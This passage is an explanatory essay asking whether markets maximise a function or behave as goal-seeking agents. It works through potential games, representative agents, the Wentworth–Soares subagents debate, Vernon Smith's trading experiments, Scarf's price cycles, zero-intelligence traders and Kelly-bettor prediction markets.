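The weights also depend on the equilibrium itself. Suppose Ann has 100 loaves and Ben has 100 cheeses, and both have the utility function 3 log(loaves) + log(cheeses). They like bread so much that a loaf trades for three cheeses, so Ann is three times as rich as Ben. After trading, she has 75 loaves and 75 cheeses, and he has 25 of each. This allocation maximises a weighted sum of their utilities in which Ann's counts three times as much as Ben's. Now suppose their utility function becomes log(loaves) + 3 log(cheeses). Ben is then three times as rich as Ann, so he ends up with 75 of each, and his utility counts three times as much as hers.

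The weights only reflect whose goods were in demand; nobody decided that Ann mattered more. We can't work out the weights until we know the prices, so the weighted sum doesn't explain why the market reached this equilibrium. It would also be a poor defence of the equilibrium, since Ann's weight is large only because she is rich.

Under the same assumptions as Negishi's result, every Pareto-efficient allocation maximises some weighted sum of utilities, so this property doesn't distinguish market equilibria from other efficient allocations. For example, a dictator who took all the bread and cheese would maximise the sum that gives him a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0. Negishi used the result to prove that an equilibrium exists, by looking for weights at which everyone's spending matches their income.

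### One cake and two budgets

If people's incomes do not depend on prices, we can know the weights in advance. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed this in 1959, in a paper about betting on horses. In their market, buyers have fixed budgets and no other use for the money.

Suppose there is one cake, and the two buyers have £1 and £3. They spend everything, so the cake costs £4, and they get 1/4 and 3/4 of it. If x is the first buyer's share, the market has maximised

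log x + 3 log(1 − x).

At the maximum, a slightly larger x adds as much to the first term as it takes from the second, so 1/x = 3/(1 − x) and x = 1/4. With natural logarithms, the function is about −2.25 at the market's shares and about −2.77 if each buyer gets half.

The result extends to many goods if people's tastes are *homothetic*, meaning that someone who becomes twice as rich buys twice as much of everything. The market then maximises the sum of the logarithms of people's utilities (on a suitable scale), weighted by their budgets. Unlike Negishi's sum, this function can be written down before the market opens, and a computer can find the equilibrium by maximising it.

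But the weights are still amounts of money. The second buyer counts three times as much as the first because she brought three times as much to spend. If both had brought £2, the function would peak at half a cake each, so whoever sets the budgets also decides what the market maximises. Fixed budgets are rare outside such examples, since most people earn their income by selling something, as Ann and Ben did. *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman, 1992) lists homothetic tastes with a fixed distribution of income among assumptions so special that few economists would find them plausible.

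### Two mineral springs

So far every trader has taken prices as given. A seller with a large share of the market can't sensibly do that, because selling more lowers the price. Augustin Cournot studied such sellers in 1838, using the example of two owners of mineral springs. Suppose their water costs nothing to supply. They sell q1 and q2 barrels a day, Q in total, and the price of a barrel is £12 minus Q.

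If the second owner sells 4 barrels, the first earns q1(8 − q1), which is highest when she also sells 4. The same is true with the owners swapped. So when each sells 4 barrels, neither can earn more by changing only her own output, which makes this a *Nash equilibrium*. The price is £4 and each owner earns £16.

The owners could do better together. Their joint profit, Q(12 − Q), is highest when they sell 6 barrels in total and earn £36 between them instead of £32. Total surplus, which includes what the buyers gain, is 12Q − Q²/2. It is highest at 12 barrels, when the water is free. The equilibrium total of 8 barrels maximises neither, but there is a function that does peak there:

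P = 12(q1 + q2) − q1² − q2² − q1q2.

P is a *potential function*, meaning that when one player alone changes action, P changes by exactly as much as that player's own payoff. Suppose each owner sells 3 barrels and the first then raises her output to 4. The price falls from £6 to £5 and her profit rises from £18 to £20. P also rises by 2, from 45 to 47. The other owner loses £3, but the change in P doesn't include this loss. P is highest, at 48, when each owner sells 4 barrels, and neither can then gain by changing her output alone.

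Total surplus is 12(q1 + q2) − ½q1² − ½q2² − q1q2, so P is total surplus minus half the sum of the squared outputs. In equilibrium, P is 64 − 16 = 48. The squares subtracted from total surplus come from the owners' power over the price. When an owner sells a little more water, total surplus rises by what the buyer pays for it, but her own profit rises by less, because she must also accept a lower price for the water she was already selling. Half of these squares measures this loss, which is hers alone because her customers save the same amount.

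### What does an oligopoly maximise?

A monopolist maximises her own profit, while a competitive industry behaves as if someone were maximising social welfare. In *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, Slade (1994) worked out the conditions under which firms in an *oligopoly*, a market with only a few sellers, also behave as if someone were maximising a "fictitious" objective function.

As we add owners to the mineral water market, the function changes from one of Slade's easy cases to the other. The formula for P still works if we include the square of each owner's output and the product of the outputs of each pair of owners.

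| Owners | Barrels sold | Total surplus (£) | Half the sum of squared outputs | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 54.00 | 18.00 | 36.00 |
| 2 | 8 | 64.00 | 16.00 | 48.00 |
| 9 | 10.8 | 71.28 | 6.48 | 64.80 |
| 99 | 11.88 | 71.99 | 0.71 | 71.28 |

With one owner, the potential is her profit. With 99, it is almost the same as total surplus, because each owner sells so little that her effect on the price hardly matters to her. The egg market and the monopolist are therefore two ends of a range, and the markets between them maximise something between total surplus and profit.

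The table gives a formula for the potential, but it is harder to say what the potential means. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, who set out the general theory of potential games in 1996, asked what the firms in a Cournot market are jointly trying to maximise and admitted that they had no answer. No owner or buyer receives the potential, and none of them has any reason to care about it.

An example with market stalls shows this more plainly than the one with springs. Four traders can each set up in the north square or the south square. In the north square each trader earns £10 if alone, £8 if there are two, £6 if there are three and £4 if there are four. In the south square the figures are £7, £5, £3 and £1. In equilibrium three traders choose the north square and one chooses the south, since anyone who moved would earn less. This is a *congestion game*, in which payoffs depend on how many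 others use the same facility. The lecture slides *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) give the potential for all such games. In this example, the potential is the sum of what each trader would earn on arrival if they arrived one at a time. It is 10 + 8 + 6 + 7 = 31 in equilibrium, and would be 30 with two traders in each square.

But the four traders earn £25 in total, not £31, and they would earn £26 if there were two in each square. The potential counts the £10 that the first trader in the north square would have earned before the other two arrived. According to Yildiz, every potential game with finitely many players and actions has the same structure as some congestion game, so this example is fairly representative.

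A potential can even be highest at an outcome that is worse for everyone than another possible outcome. In Yildiz's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 5 each if they cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. The potential is 0 when both cooperate, 1 when one defects and 2 when both do, so it is highest when each player gets 1 instead of 5.

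More than one function peaks at the equilibrium. In the mineral water market, the product q1q2(12 − Q), like P, is highest at 4 barrels each. It is an *ordinal* potential, which rises whenever an owner's change of output raises her own profit, but not necessarily by the same amount. The two functions rank some other outcomes differently. P is higher if the owners sell 6 barrels and 1 barrel than if they sell 2 each, while the product is lower. We can't tell which function is the owners' joint objective by watching which changes they choose to make, because every profitable change raises both. One might prefer P because it also tracks the size of the gains and because, as Yildiz notes, an exact potential is unique apart from an added constant. These properties make P more informative, but they don't mean that anyone is aiming at it.

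### Real revenue

Many industries have *monopolistic competition*, in which each firm sells a slightly different version of a product and new firms can enter. Dhingra and Morrow (2019), in *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity Under Firm Heterogeneity*, studied a model in which firms pay to enter before they know how efficient they will be. Firms with high costs then leave, and each remaining firm sells one variety of the product.

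Their market maximises total *real revenue*, subject to the amount of labour in the economy and taking as given the market's own cut-off for how efficient a firm must be to stay. If u(q) is the utility a consumer gets from q units of a variety, real revenue from that variety is u′(q)q, where u′(q) is the marginal utility at q. Real revenue therefore counts every unit at the marginal utility of the last one bought. A planner who wanted to make consumers as well off as possible would instead maximise the total of u(q), which includes the extra benefit of the earlier units.

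Dhingra and Morrow explain the result by competition for workers. If a group of firms made less revenue from its workers than it could, it would have to pay them less than other firms paid for the same labour, which can't happen when the labour market is in equilibrium.

Whether this is good for consumers depends on the shape of u. If u(q) is the square root of q, real revenue is always half of utility, so maximising one also maximises the other. But if u(q) is log(1 + q), real revenue is about 72 per cent of utility at one unit, 54 per cent at three and 39 per cent at nine. Maximising revenue then gives too little weight to the varieties that people consume most. Dhingra and Morrow find that in cases like this, the large, low-cost firms produce too little and too many small firms enter.

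The market's maximum and the planner's coincide only if u(q) is a power of q, such as its square root, in which case every firm adds the same percentage markup to its costs. Most of the evidence that Dhingra and Morrow review shows more productive manufacturers charging higher markups instead. So a market can maximise a definite quantity that is the wrong one for the public.

### When there is no such function

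Most games have no exact potential. In Yildiz's test, two players take turns changing their actions until both are back where they started, and we add up what each mover gained or lost at each step. If the game has an exact potential, the total must be zero, just as someone who walks in a loop descends as far as she climbs. In the prisoner's dilemma the steps are worth +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the game passes. If the second player instead gets 2 rather than 1 when both defect, the total becomes 1 and the game no longer has an exact potential.

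Almost any small change to the payoffs removes a game's exact potential. Cournot's mineral water market has one because its demand curve is a straight line, and Yildiz shows that it has none if demand is not linear.

The product would still be an ordinal potential after the bend, as long as the firms have the same constant costs. Some other markets don't have even an ordinal potential. Suppose a well-known soap company wants its boxes to look different from an imitator's, and the imitator wants them to look the same. Both start with blue boxes. The company switches to green, the imitator follows, the company goes back to blue, and the imitator follows again. Each switch benefits the firm that makes it, so an ordinal potential would have to rise every time. No function can do that, because it must have the same value at the end as at the start, when both firms also had blue boxes.

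Economists have often hoped to find a single utility function that describes what the whole market would do at any prices. Macroeconomists call the imaginary person with this function the *representative agent*. Negishi's sum doesn't provide one, because its weights fit only one equilibrium. Kirman describes a similar trick, in which an economist invents a consumer who would choose the economy's total consumption at the equilibrium prices. After a policy change, there is generally no reason to expect this consumer's choices to still match the economy's.

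The main obstacle is a result by Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu, published in several parts in the 1970s. It concerns *excess demand*, which is how much more of each good people want at given prices than they have. In textbook models of exchange, each person's excess demand has three simple properties, and so does the market's total. It does not jump when prices change slightly. Its total value across all goods is zero, since people pay for what they buy with what they sell. Doubling all prices leaves it unchanged.

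The theorem shows that these are the only properties the market is sure to inherit. Debreu proved that any pattern of excess demand with these properties could be produced by some group of textbook consumers, at all prices above a minimum that we can make as small as we like. The market as a whole may therefore choose one bundle when it could have afforded a second, and later choose the second when it could have afforded the first. No textbook consumer would do that, so no single utility function could describe those choices.

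This theorem shows that such odd behaviour is possible, but not that any actual economy behaves this way. Kirman and Koch proved that total demand can be as strange as we like even if everyone has the same tastes and almost the same income.

Large differences between people may help make a market orderly. Kirman reports work by the economist Jean-Michel Grandmont in which very widely spread tastes produce a well-behaved market with a single stable equilibrium. The individuals in that model don't have to maximise anything, as long as they stay within their budgets. So a market's orderly behaviour isn't evidence that the people in it are maximisers, since individual maximising is neither necessary nor sufficient for order.

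In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv require a representative agent's preferences to have the same structure as those of the people it represents. They find that such an agent exists only if everyone's utility is linear in what they receive, which would make a tenth egg worth as much as the first, and few people value goods that way.

### A representative whom nobody agrees with

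Even if an economy does have a representative agent, whose choices match the total choices of its members both before and after a change of policy, that agent's preferences can be a very bad guide to which policy to choose. Kirman shows that the representative may prefer the situation before the change while every member prefers the situation after it.

Jerison gave the first numerical example in 1984. It has two people, each with a fixed share of total income. An economist who saw only their combined purchases could explain them perfectly as the choices of one consistent consumer. But that consumer ranks two of the situations in the opposite order from both people.

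This is possible because the representative's utility function is derived from total purchases, without information about who got what. It can't happen in the special case of homothetic tastes and fixed income shares, because the representative's utility is then built from individuals' utilities, and anything that benefits everyone also raises it. Outside such cases, we can use a function to predict a market's behaviour correctly and still learn nothing from it about whether the people in the market are better off. Kirman says it is easy to find macroeconomists who treat a gain for the representative as a gain for society.

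### Markets that nobody can exploit

Another argument that markets have a utility function starts from how hard they are to exploit. Exploiting a trader means offering him a series of trades that he accepts one by one but that leave him with less than he started with. Someone who preferred apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples might pay a little for each swap and end up with the same fruit and less money. *Coherence arguments* try to show that anyone who can't be exploited, and who doesn't waste resources in other ways, must be maximising some utility function. Financial markets are famously hard to exploit, so one might expect them to have such a function.

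In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that markets don't maximise a utility function over their total stocks. The trades a market will accept depend on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which an outsider may not be able to see. Suppose Alice and Bob own 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms between them. Alice cares twice as much about peppers, with the utility function 2 log(peppers) + log(mushrooms), and Bob cares twice as much about mushrooms. A stranger offers to give them one pepper in exchange for one mushroom. If Alice owns nearly everything, she accepts, because a pepper is worth about two mushrooms to her. If Bob owns nearly everything, he refuses. The total stock is the same in both cases, so no utility function over total stocks explains both answers.

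Alice's and Bob's tastes come from *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), in which Nate Soares, also an AI alignment researcher, reconstructs an argument he had with Wentworth. Soares first replied that total stocks are the wrong thing to look at, because a market could have consistent preferences about who owns what that look inconsistent to someone who sees only the totals.

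Wentworth answered that the market would still turn down free goods. For example, Alice and Bob might get two offers. The first takes one pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms. The second gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Alice blocks the first and Bob blocks the second. A single maximiser would accept both, because together they leave Alice two peppers better off and Bob no worse off.

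Soares replied that sensible traders wouldn't either. They would accept both offers, Alice would give Bob a pepper, and each would be one pepper better off. This persuaded Wentworth, at least about markets of fairly intelligent agents. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and a co-author say the earlier argument was wrong because it allowed people to trade goods but not to sign contracts.

The post illustrates this with two friends who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But one vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and the other vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair has no complete ranking of the three. If each gives up that veto in return for the other's, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If one kind of offer is more common than the other, they can use a lottery to decide who gives up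 what, so that neither loses on average. According to the post, traders have a reason to keep signing such contracts until the whole group acts as one maximiser, so if real markets have no representative agent, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts.

*Why Not Subagents?* presents this argument informally, and it has some gaps. The argument assumes that the traders expect the same offers in future, although the paper suggests that bets or insurance might help if they don't. One commenter on the paper, apparently the philosopher Elliott Thornley, objects that it considers only one rule for deciding with incomplete preferences, under which the group turns down a trade if any member ranks it below what they already have. A group with a different rule might avoid the waste without ranking every pair of options.

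Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't determine what the market would maximise. There are usually many contracts that would benefit everyone, so the traders have to bargain over which to sign. Soares says the outcome depends on further facts about the traders, such as what each considers fair. The market's utility function would therefore depend on which agreement they reached.

Soares also accepts that many existing systems are worse at taking gains than at avoiding exploitation. Human traders often can't foresee the relevant offers, or would spend more on lawyers than the contract was worth. AI agents that could write and enforce contracts cheaply might come closer to acting as a single maximiser. Wentworth still doubts that a system that starts as a market of weak agents would necessarily change in this way as it became more intelligent.

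### Soap films

Like the ball at the bottom of its bowl, soap films and hanging chains minimise something without aiming to. A film stretched across a bent wire settles into a shape with a smaller area than any slightly different one, and a chain between two posts takes the shape with the lowest centre of gravity.

For any outcome, even a traffic jam, we can invent a function that it maximises by assigning 1 to that outcome and 0 to every other.

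We should call a maximand the market's goal only if we can state the function without knowing the outcome and it stays the same when circumstances change. The function that equals 1 for yesterday's traffic fails this test completely. Negishi's sum also does poorly, because its weights reversed when Ann and Ben began to prefer cheese. The potential does much better. Knowing only the demand for mineral water and its cost, we can predict that two owners will sell 8 barrels and that a third would raise the total to 9. But the chain passes this test too, since we can work out its shape before anyone hangs it.

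The claim that a market has an end would be more convincing if the market reached an outcome because that outcome maximised some function. Something like this happens in many wholesale electricity markets. Generators and buyers submit bids, and the operator's software searches for the schedule with the largest total surplus, measured by those bids. If the operator replaced surplus with another function, the software would choose a different schedule. The function helps to bring about the result because people wrote it into the software, so the market's purpose is one they assigned.

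The mineral water market does not have the potential as its goal, because nothing in it responds to a fall in the potential and acts to reverse it. Each owner responds to their own profit, and the potential rises only because it happens to change by the same amount when one owner acts alone. If the owners signed a binding agreement, they would each cut their output from 4 barrels to 3. Their profits would rise from £16 to £18 each, while the potential would fall from 48 to 45, and neither owner would have any reason to push it back up.

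## Whether a market behaves like a goal-seeking system

Nothing in the market for mineral water restores the potential when it falls, but other features of markets do recover after a disturbance, as egg sales did after the flood. A thermostat similarly restores a room's temperature, and few people object to saying that it works to keep the room warm. Philosophers require more than this before they call a group an agent, and their conditions are precise enough to test on real and simulated markets.

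### Sunflowers, robots and the bond market

In *Five elements of group agency*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2023) starts from the idea that an agent is a system that acts to bring about certain goals. This alone would make a sunflower an agent, because it reliably turns to face the sun. Pettit therefore requires an agent to pursue its goal across situations that vary by more than the angle of the sun. His example is a robot that stands fallen objects upright on a table. The robot has to detect that a bottle is on its side, register its size and distance, and adjust its movements accordingly. So it needs representations of its surroundings that change with the evidence and guide its actions. It may fail in poor light or knock a glass off the table, but it must succeed reliably in normal conditions.

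A *group agent* is a group organised so that it has goals and representations of its own, acts on them, and continues to do so when its members change, as a company does when new staff replace the old. Pettit contrasts a company with strangers on a beach who form a chain to rescue a drowning child. The strangers act together, but nothing about how they are organised determines what the group would have done had the child been stuck on a cliff. A company has procedures for working out what to do in new situations.

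When many people sell a government's bonds, the government has to pay more to borrow, and newspapers may report that the bond market wants lower spending. On the account in Pettit and Christian List's *Group Agency* (2011), this can only be a metaphor. Each seller had their own reasons, no procedure turns their opinions into an opinion of the market, and nobody has the authority to speak for it. If the government cuts spending, it can't hold the market to a promise of cheaper loans, because nobody could make that promise on the market's behalf.

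Pettit also requires the members of a human group agent to intentionally go along with how it works. They can do so reluctantly, like a worker who takes a job to avoid starving. But they must at least foresee that they are contributing to what the group does, and a bond trader may never have considered that their trades contribute to what the market does.

Markets may still be groups in a weaker sense. In *Why are markets social groups?*, Balcerowski argues that people in a market share a readiness to trade with partners they have not yet chosen, and that a transaction is a collective action because buyer and seller share a standard for its success. That would make a market like the people on the beach, who act together without forming an agent.

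Pettit counts an ant colony as an agent because it keeps itself going through changes in food sources and nesting sites, although the ants never agreed to form one. He assumes that people could not form an agent this way, because we regard whatever we do for a group's purpose as our own action, which others can ask us to justify. This argument is not very strong. A farmer who drops her price at noon can justify doing so, and she helps to clear the market whether or not she has ever thought about clearing it. Nor does the argument apply to a market in which programs do the trading. So the lack of consenting members doesn't settle whether a market is an agent, and we still need to look at how markets behave.

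### Prices that recover

Starting in 1955, the economist Vernon Smith ran trading games, mostly with undergraduates. *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith 1962) describes ten of them. Each buyer got a card showing the most he could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller got a card showing the least she could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. For five to ten minutes, people raised their hands and called out prices, which anyone on the other side could accept. Then a new round began with the same cards, and each buyer could buy another unit and each seller could sell another.

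In the first game, the buyers' and sellers' cards ran from $0.75 to $3.25, so the rules allowed a wide range of prices. Supply equalled demand at $2.00. The average prices in the five rounds were $1.80, $1.86, $2.02, $2.03 and $2.03. In some later games, Vernon Smith gave buyers new cards partway through to see whether prices would move to the new equilibrium.

| Game | Equilibrium price ($) | Average price in each round ($) |
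|---|---|---|
| Fifth, at first | 3.125 | 3.12, 3.13, 3.11, 3.12 |
| Fifth, after demand rose | 3.45 | 3.68, 3.52 |
| Sixth, at first | 10.75 | 5.29, 7.17, 9.06, 10.90 |
| Sixth, after demand fell | 8.75 | 9.14 |
| Fourth, at first | 3.10 | 3.53, 3.37, 3.32, 3.32 |
| Fourth, after demand fell | 3.10 | 3.25, 3.30, 3.29 |

The fifth game, played by a graduate class in economic theory, behaved most like a thermostat. When demand rose and one seller dropped out, prices overshot the new equilibrium of $3.45. Two sellers with costs of $3.50 and $3.70 were able to sell, even though their costs were above the equilibrium price. By the next round neither could sell, and prices were falling.

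This looks like correction. Vernon Smith's explanation was that traders watch offers and deals and change their bargaining in response. A seller who sold her unit cheaply and then saw others get much more will hold out longer next time. The errors that drive the process are therefore errors from some trader's point of view.

This mattered in the fourth game, where every seller had the same cost, $3.10, which was also the equilibrium price, so no seller would have made a profit at equilibrium. The sellers held out together, and the price settled about 20 cents higher. It stayed there even when demand fell. If the market's goal was the equilibrium price, it fell short for seven rounds and stopped correcting. It did better if the goal was total surplus, since the price only divides the gains between buyers and sellers, and nine of the ten predicted trades went through in each of the first four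 rounds. Vernon Smith later repeated the game with real money, paying traders a few cents for each deal, even one at their limit price, and by the third round every trade took place at exactly $3.10.

In the eighth game, only sellers could call out prices. In the first round some buyers paid as much as $2.80 and then saw others pay $2.00. They refused high offers from then on, and the average price stayed below the equilibrium of $2.25. It moved back as soon as buyers could call out prices too. The other markets still corrected themselves, just as a thermostat regulates temperature even though cutting a wire would stop it. But self-correction depends on a market's rules, so we can't assume it of markets in general.

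### Prices that never settle

Each of these games had a single good. In an economy with several goods, a change in the price of one affects demand for the others. Herbert Scarf showed in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (1960) that prices may then cycle forever without reaching equilibrium.

His simplest example has three people and three goods. Suppose a baker, a cheesemaker and a winemaker each own one unit of what they make. The baker wants equal amounts of bread and cheese, the cheesemaker wants equal amounts of cheese and wine, and the winemaker wants equal amounts of wine and bread. The price of each good rises when people want more of it than there is and falls when they want less, at a speed equal to the gap between the amount wanted and the amount available. The only equilibrium is when all three prices are the same, so that each person sells half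 of what they own and every market clears.

Now suppose bread costs £2 and the other goods £1 each. The baker has one unit of bread, worth £2. A unit of bread and a unit of cheese together cost £3, so she can afford two-thirds of a unit of each, and she sells the remaining third of her bread. The winemaker has £1 to spend and his pair of goods also costs £3, so he wants a third of a unit of bread. Supply of bread equals demand, so its price doesn't move, even though it is twice what it should be.

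The other two markets are out of balance. The baker wants two-thirds of a unit of cheese, but the cheesemaker offers only half a unit. The winemaker offers two-thirds of a unit of wine, but the cheesemaker wants only half a unit. So the price of cheese rises and the price of wine falls, and once cheese costs more than wine, the price of bread starts to fall. Cheese is then the expensive good. The cheesemaker is now rich and wants wine, so the price of wine rises next, and after that bread becomes expensive again.

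Scarf proved that this goes on indefinitely. As the prices move, their product and the sum of their squares both stay constant. Here the product is 2 and the squares add up to 6. Three equal prices whose squares add up to 6 would have a product of about 2.83, so the prices can never become equal. Every price follows the rule that makes a single market look self-correcting, but each adjustment moves the shortage to another good.

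The example is extreme, since nobody in it would accept more cheese in place of even a little bread. But Scarf found similar cycles with more ordinary tastes and thought instability was fairly common. He also listed cases in which prices are known to settle. One is when there are only two goods, as there were in effect in Vernon Smith's games, where people exchanged one good for money. Another is when all goods are *gross substitutes*, meaning that a rise in the price of one makes people want more of every other, as with butter and margarine but not cars and petrol.

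Scarf offered three interpretations of his result. Real economies might be unstable in this way, though he called it presumptuous to attribute part of the business cycle to that instability. The tastes in his examples might be unrealistic, or prices might not adjust by the rule he assumed. *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example* (Kumar and Shubik, 2004) supports the third interpretation by showing that the same equilibrium can be unstable under one adjustment rule and stable under another.

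However, *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) reports an experiment in which people traded Scarf's goods in an auction like Vernon Smith's, without Scarf's rule. Average prices converged when Scarf's model predicted they would, and otherwise circled in the direction it predicted. So the cycles do not depend on the artificial rule, and how far actual economies share them depends mostly on how their goods complement or substitute for one another. Even if a market for a single good corrects itself, we can infer little about whether a whole economy does.

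### Traders who bid at random

A company can lose any of its employees and continue to pursue its goals. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) made a more drastic change to an auction, replacing all the human traders with programs that chose their bids and offers at random. The programs had no memory and did not try to make a profit. Buying programs bid between zero and what the good was worth to them, and selling programs made offers between their cost and an upper limit, so neither could trade at a loss.

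Gode and Sunder measured *allocative efficiency*, the traders' total surplus as a percentage of the maximum possible. It was close to 100 per cent with random traders and the no-loss rule. They concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction and hardly depends on the traders' motives, intelligence or learning. They added that Adam Smith's invisible hand may be more powerful than some had thought, since it can produce collective rationality from individual irrationality.

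The egg market shows why this happens. The no-loss rule alone would allow the £9 household to buy from the £8 farmer, the £7 household from the £6 farmer, the £5 household from the £4 farmer and the £3 household from the £2 farmer, for a total surplus of £4 instead of £10. But the auction sells to the highest bidder, and if households bid at random up to their limits, the £9 household outbids the £3 household five times out of six. So the households that value eggs most usually get them, and the farmers with the lowest costs usually sell them.

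The most likely mistake also reduces the surplus only slightly. If the £5 household and the £6 farmer both trade, three trays change hands and the surplus is £9, which is still 90 per cent of the maximum.

In this respect a market is much more robust than a company, which would not last long if it replaced its whole staff with programs that chose at random. But critics have pointed out several limits to the result. In 1997 Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten argued that random traders bring the average price close to equilibrium only when supply and demand have roughly symmetrical shapes. They fail in Vernon Smith's fourth game, in which every seller had a cost of $3.10. Random sellers would never ask for less than $3.10 and would nearly always ask for more, so the average price would be too high. It would stay too high because nothing in these programs changes from one round to the next. Cliff and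 Bruten designed traders with a simple learning rule to solve the problem.

It is also doubtful that the no-loss rule belongs to the market. The market lets a household with £20 pay £12 for eggs it values at £9. The household's own good sense prevents the purchase, so the programs had a little of the intelligence they were supposed to lack. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates Gode and Sunder's results and traces them to a previously unnoticed assumption about the auction's trading rules. Greater intelligence can also make a market less efficient. In the simulations in *Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency*, markets of smart traders became more efficient when rules restricted what the traders could do.

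None of this refutes the main finding. Gode and Sunder (1997) put that finding more carefully in *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient*, where they say that the rules produce high efficiency as long as traders stay within them. But it does affect whether robustness can prove that a market seeks a goal. Random traders achieve a high surplus without correcting anything. If a round goes badly, the next is no better on average. The auction works on them like a sieve, which separates stones from sand however it is shaken, though nobody considers it an agent. Vernon Smith's students did correct their mistakes, because they were learning.

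### What a price represents

Hayek's 1945 argument about scattered knowledge, which uses the price of tin as an example, is the best reason to think that a market has something like representations. But a representation has to be about something, so that it can be right or wrong, and it is hard to say what the price of tin is about. The price could rise by the same amount because a mine flooded or because someone found a new use for tin. Hayek thought it an advantage that buyers did not need to know which, but a price that doesn't distinguish between the two causes can't be the market's belief that a mine has flooded.

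A *prediction market* is a clearer case. People trade contracts that pay £1 if a certain event happens, so we can read the price as a probability. Some bettors follow the *Kelly rule*, betting to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that when everyone does this, the price is the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by wealth.

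Suppose two Kelly bettors start with £60 each and bet every week on whether it will rain on Saturday. One always gives rain a probability of 0.8 and the other always gives it 0.4. Because they have equal wealth, the price of a contract that pays £1 if it rains is midway between their probabilities, at 0.6, or 60p. A Kelly bettor whose probability p is above the price m stakes a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of her wealth. For the first bettor this is 0.2/0.4, or half, so she spends £30 on 50 contracts. The second buys contracts that pay £1 if it stays dry, which cost 40p each. He gives dry weather a probability of 0.6, so he stakes 0.2/0.6, or a third, and spends £20 on 50 contracts. Together they stake £50, which covers the £50 owed to whichever of them wins.

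| | First bettor | Second bettor | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £60 | £60 | 0.60 |
| If it rains | £80 | £40 | 0.67 |
| If it stays dry | £30 | £90 | 0.50 |

After a wet Saturday the first bettor has two-thirds of the money and the second has one-third, so the new price is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or about 0.67. An ideal reasoner would arrive at the same figure if she began by thinking that the true probability of rain was either 0.8 or 0.4, with each equally likely. At first she would expect rain with probability 0.6. After it rained, she would use Bayes' theorem to raise her confidence in the higher figure to 2/3, and would then expect rain next time with probability 0.67. The bettors' shares of the money change exactly as her confidence in the two hypotheses does.

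The market also learns well. The probability its prices give any record of wet and dry Saturdays is the average of the two bettors' probabilities for that record, weighted by their starting money. So however long the record, the market gives it at least half the probability that the better forecaster did. In simulations of an event with a fixed probability, Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the price converged to the true frequency. They also studied bettors who stake only part of the amount given by the Kelly rule. Such bettors act as if they believed a probability between their own and the market's, and the price then depends more on recent results than on old ones.

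After the wet Saturday, the market's probability of rain differs from both bettors' probabilities. This alone proves little, since the average height of the people in a room may also match no one's height. The price is more like a belief than that average is because it responds correctly to evidence, even though neither bettor ever changes their opinion. The learning happens only through changes in how money is distributed between them.

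But the price also responds to things that aren't evidence. If the first bettor inherits £120 before the first Saturday, she has three-quarters of the money and the price rises from 0.60 to 0.70, although nobody has learned anything about the weather. People's beliefs also change for bad reasons, and Pettit allows an agent to go wrong in abnormal conditions. But the inheritance isn't an abnormal condition for this market, because its prices always depend on the bettors' wealth. If the first bettor's forecasts are poor, she will gradually lose her inheritance and the influence it gives her, but until then it will continue to affect the price.

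The robot's representation of a fallen bottle makes the robot reach for it. A price of 0.67 may lead a café to put up its awning, and it affects how much each of the two bettors stakes, but the café and the bettors act for their own purposes. The market has a belief if a belief only has to track evidence, but if a belief also has to guide the believer towards a goal, we still need to find a goal that belongs to the market.

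### The intentional stance

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for whether a thing has beliefs and goals that doesn't require finding them inside it. We take the intentional stance when we assume that something is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Most people play against a chess computer this way. Dennett held that if the method predicts a thing's behaviour reliably and in detail, the thing really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to discover.

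Daniel Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he placed an order. They would still miss something if they did not see that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Someone who predicted every bid in a market might likewise miss a real pattern if they did not notice that many different sequences of bids lead to the same households buying eggs.

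However, we can describe that pattern without mentioning beliefs or desires. If we know what eggs are worth to each household and what they cost each farmer, we can use supply and demand to predict roughly who will trade. To support the intentional stance, we would need cases where it predicts better than supply and demand. In Vernon Smith's fourth game it predicts no better, because assuming that the market wants to reach equilibrium gives the same price as supply and demand, $3.10. The actual price settled about 20 cents higher, which makes more sense once we consider what the sellers stood to gain by accepting less.

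AI researchers have developed more exact tests to tell when a trained system is pursuing a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. If heating made rooms colder, the thermostat's designer would have wired it differently, but the thermostat itself would keep turning on the heating.

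We can apply this to the egg market by changing how its trades affect total surplus. Suppose the £4 farmer's hens begin to foul a stream, which costs her neighbours £5 for every tray she produces, so each of her trays now costs society £9. The best arrangement is for the £2 and £6 farmers to supply the £9 and £7 households, for a surplus of £8. But the £4 farmer doesn't bear the cost of the pollution, so she still undersells the £6 farmer. The surplus drops to £5, and no one in the market has a reason to change the trades, whereas a system that aimed at total surplus would have switched to the £6 farmer.

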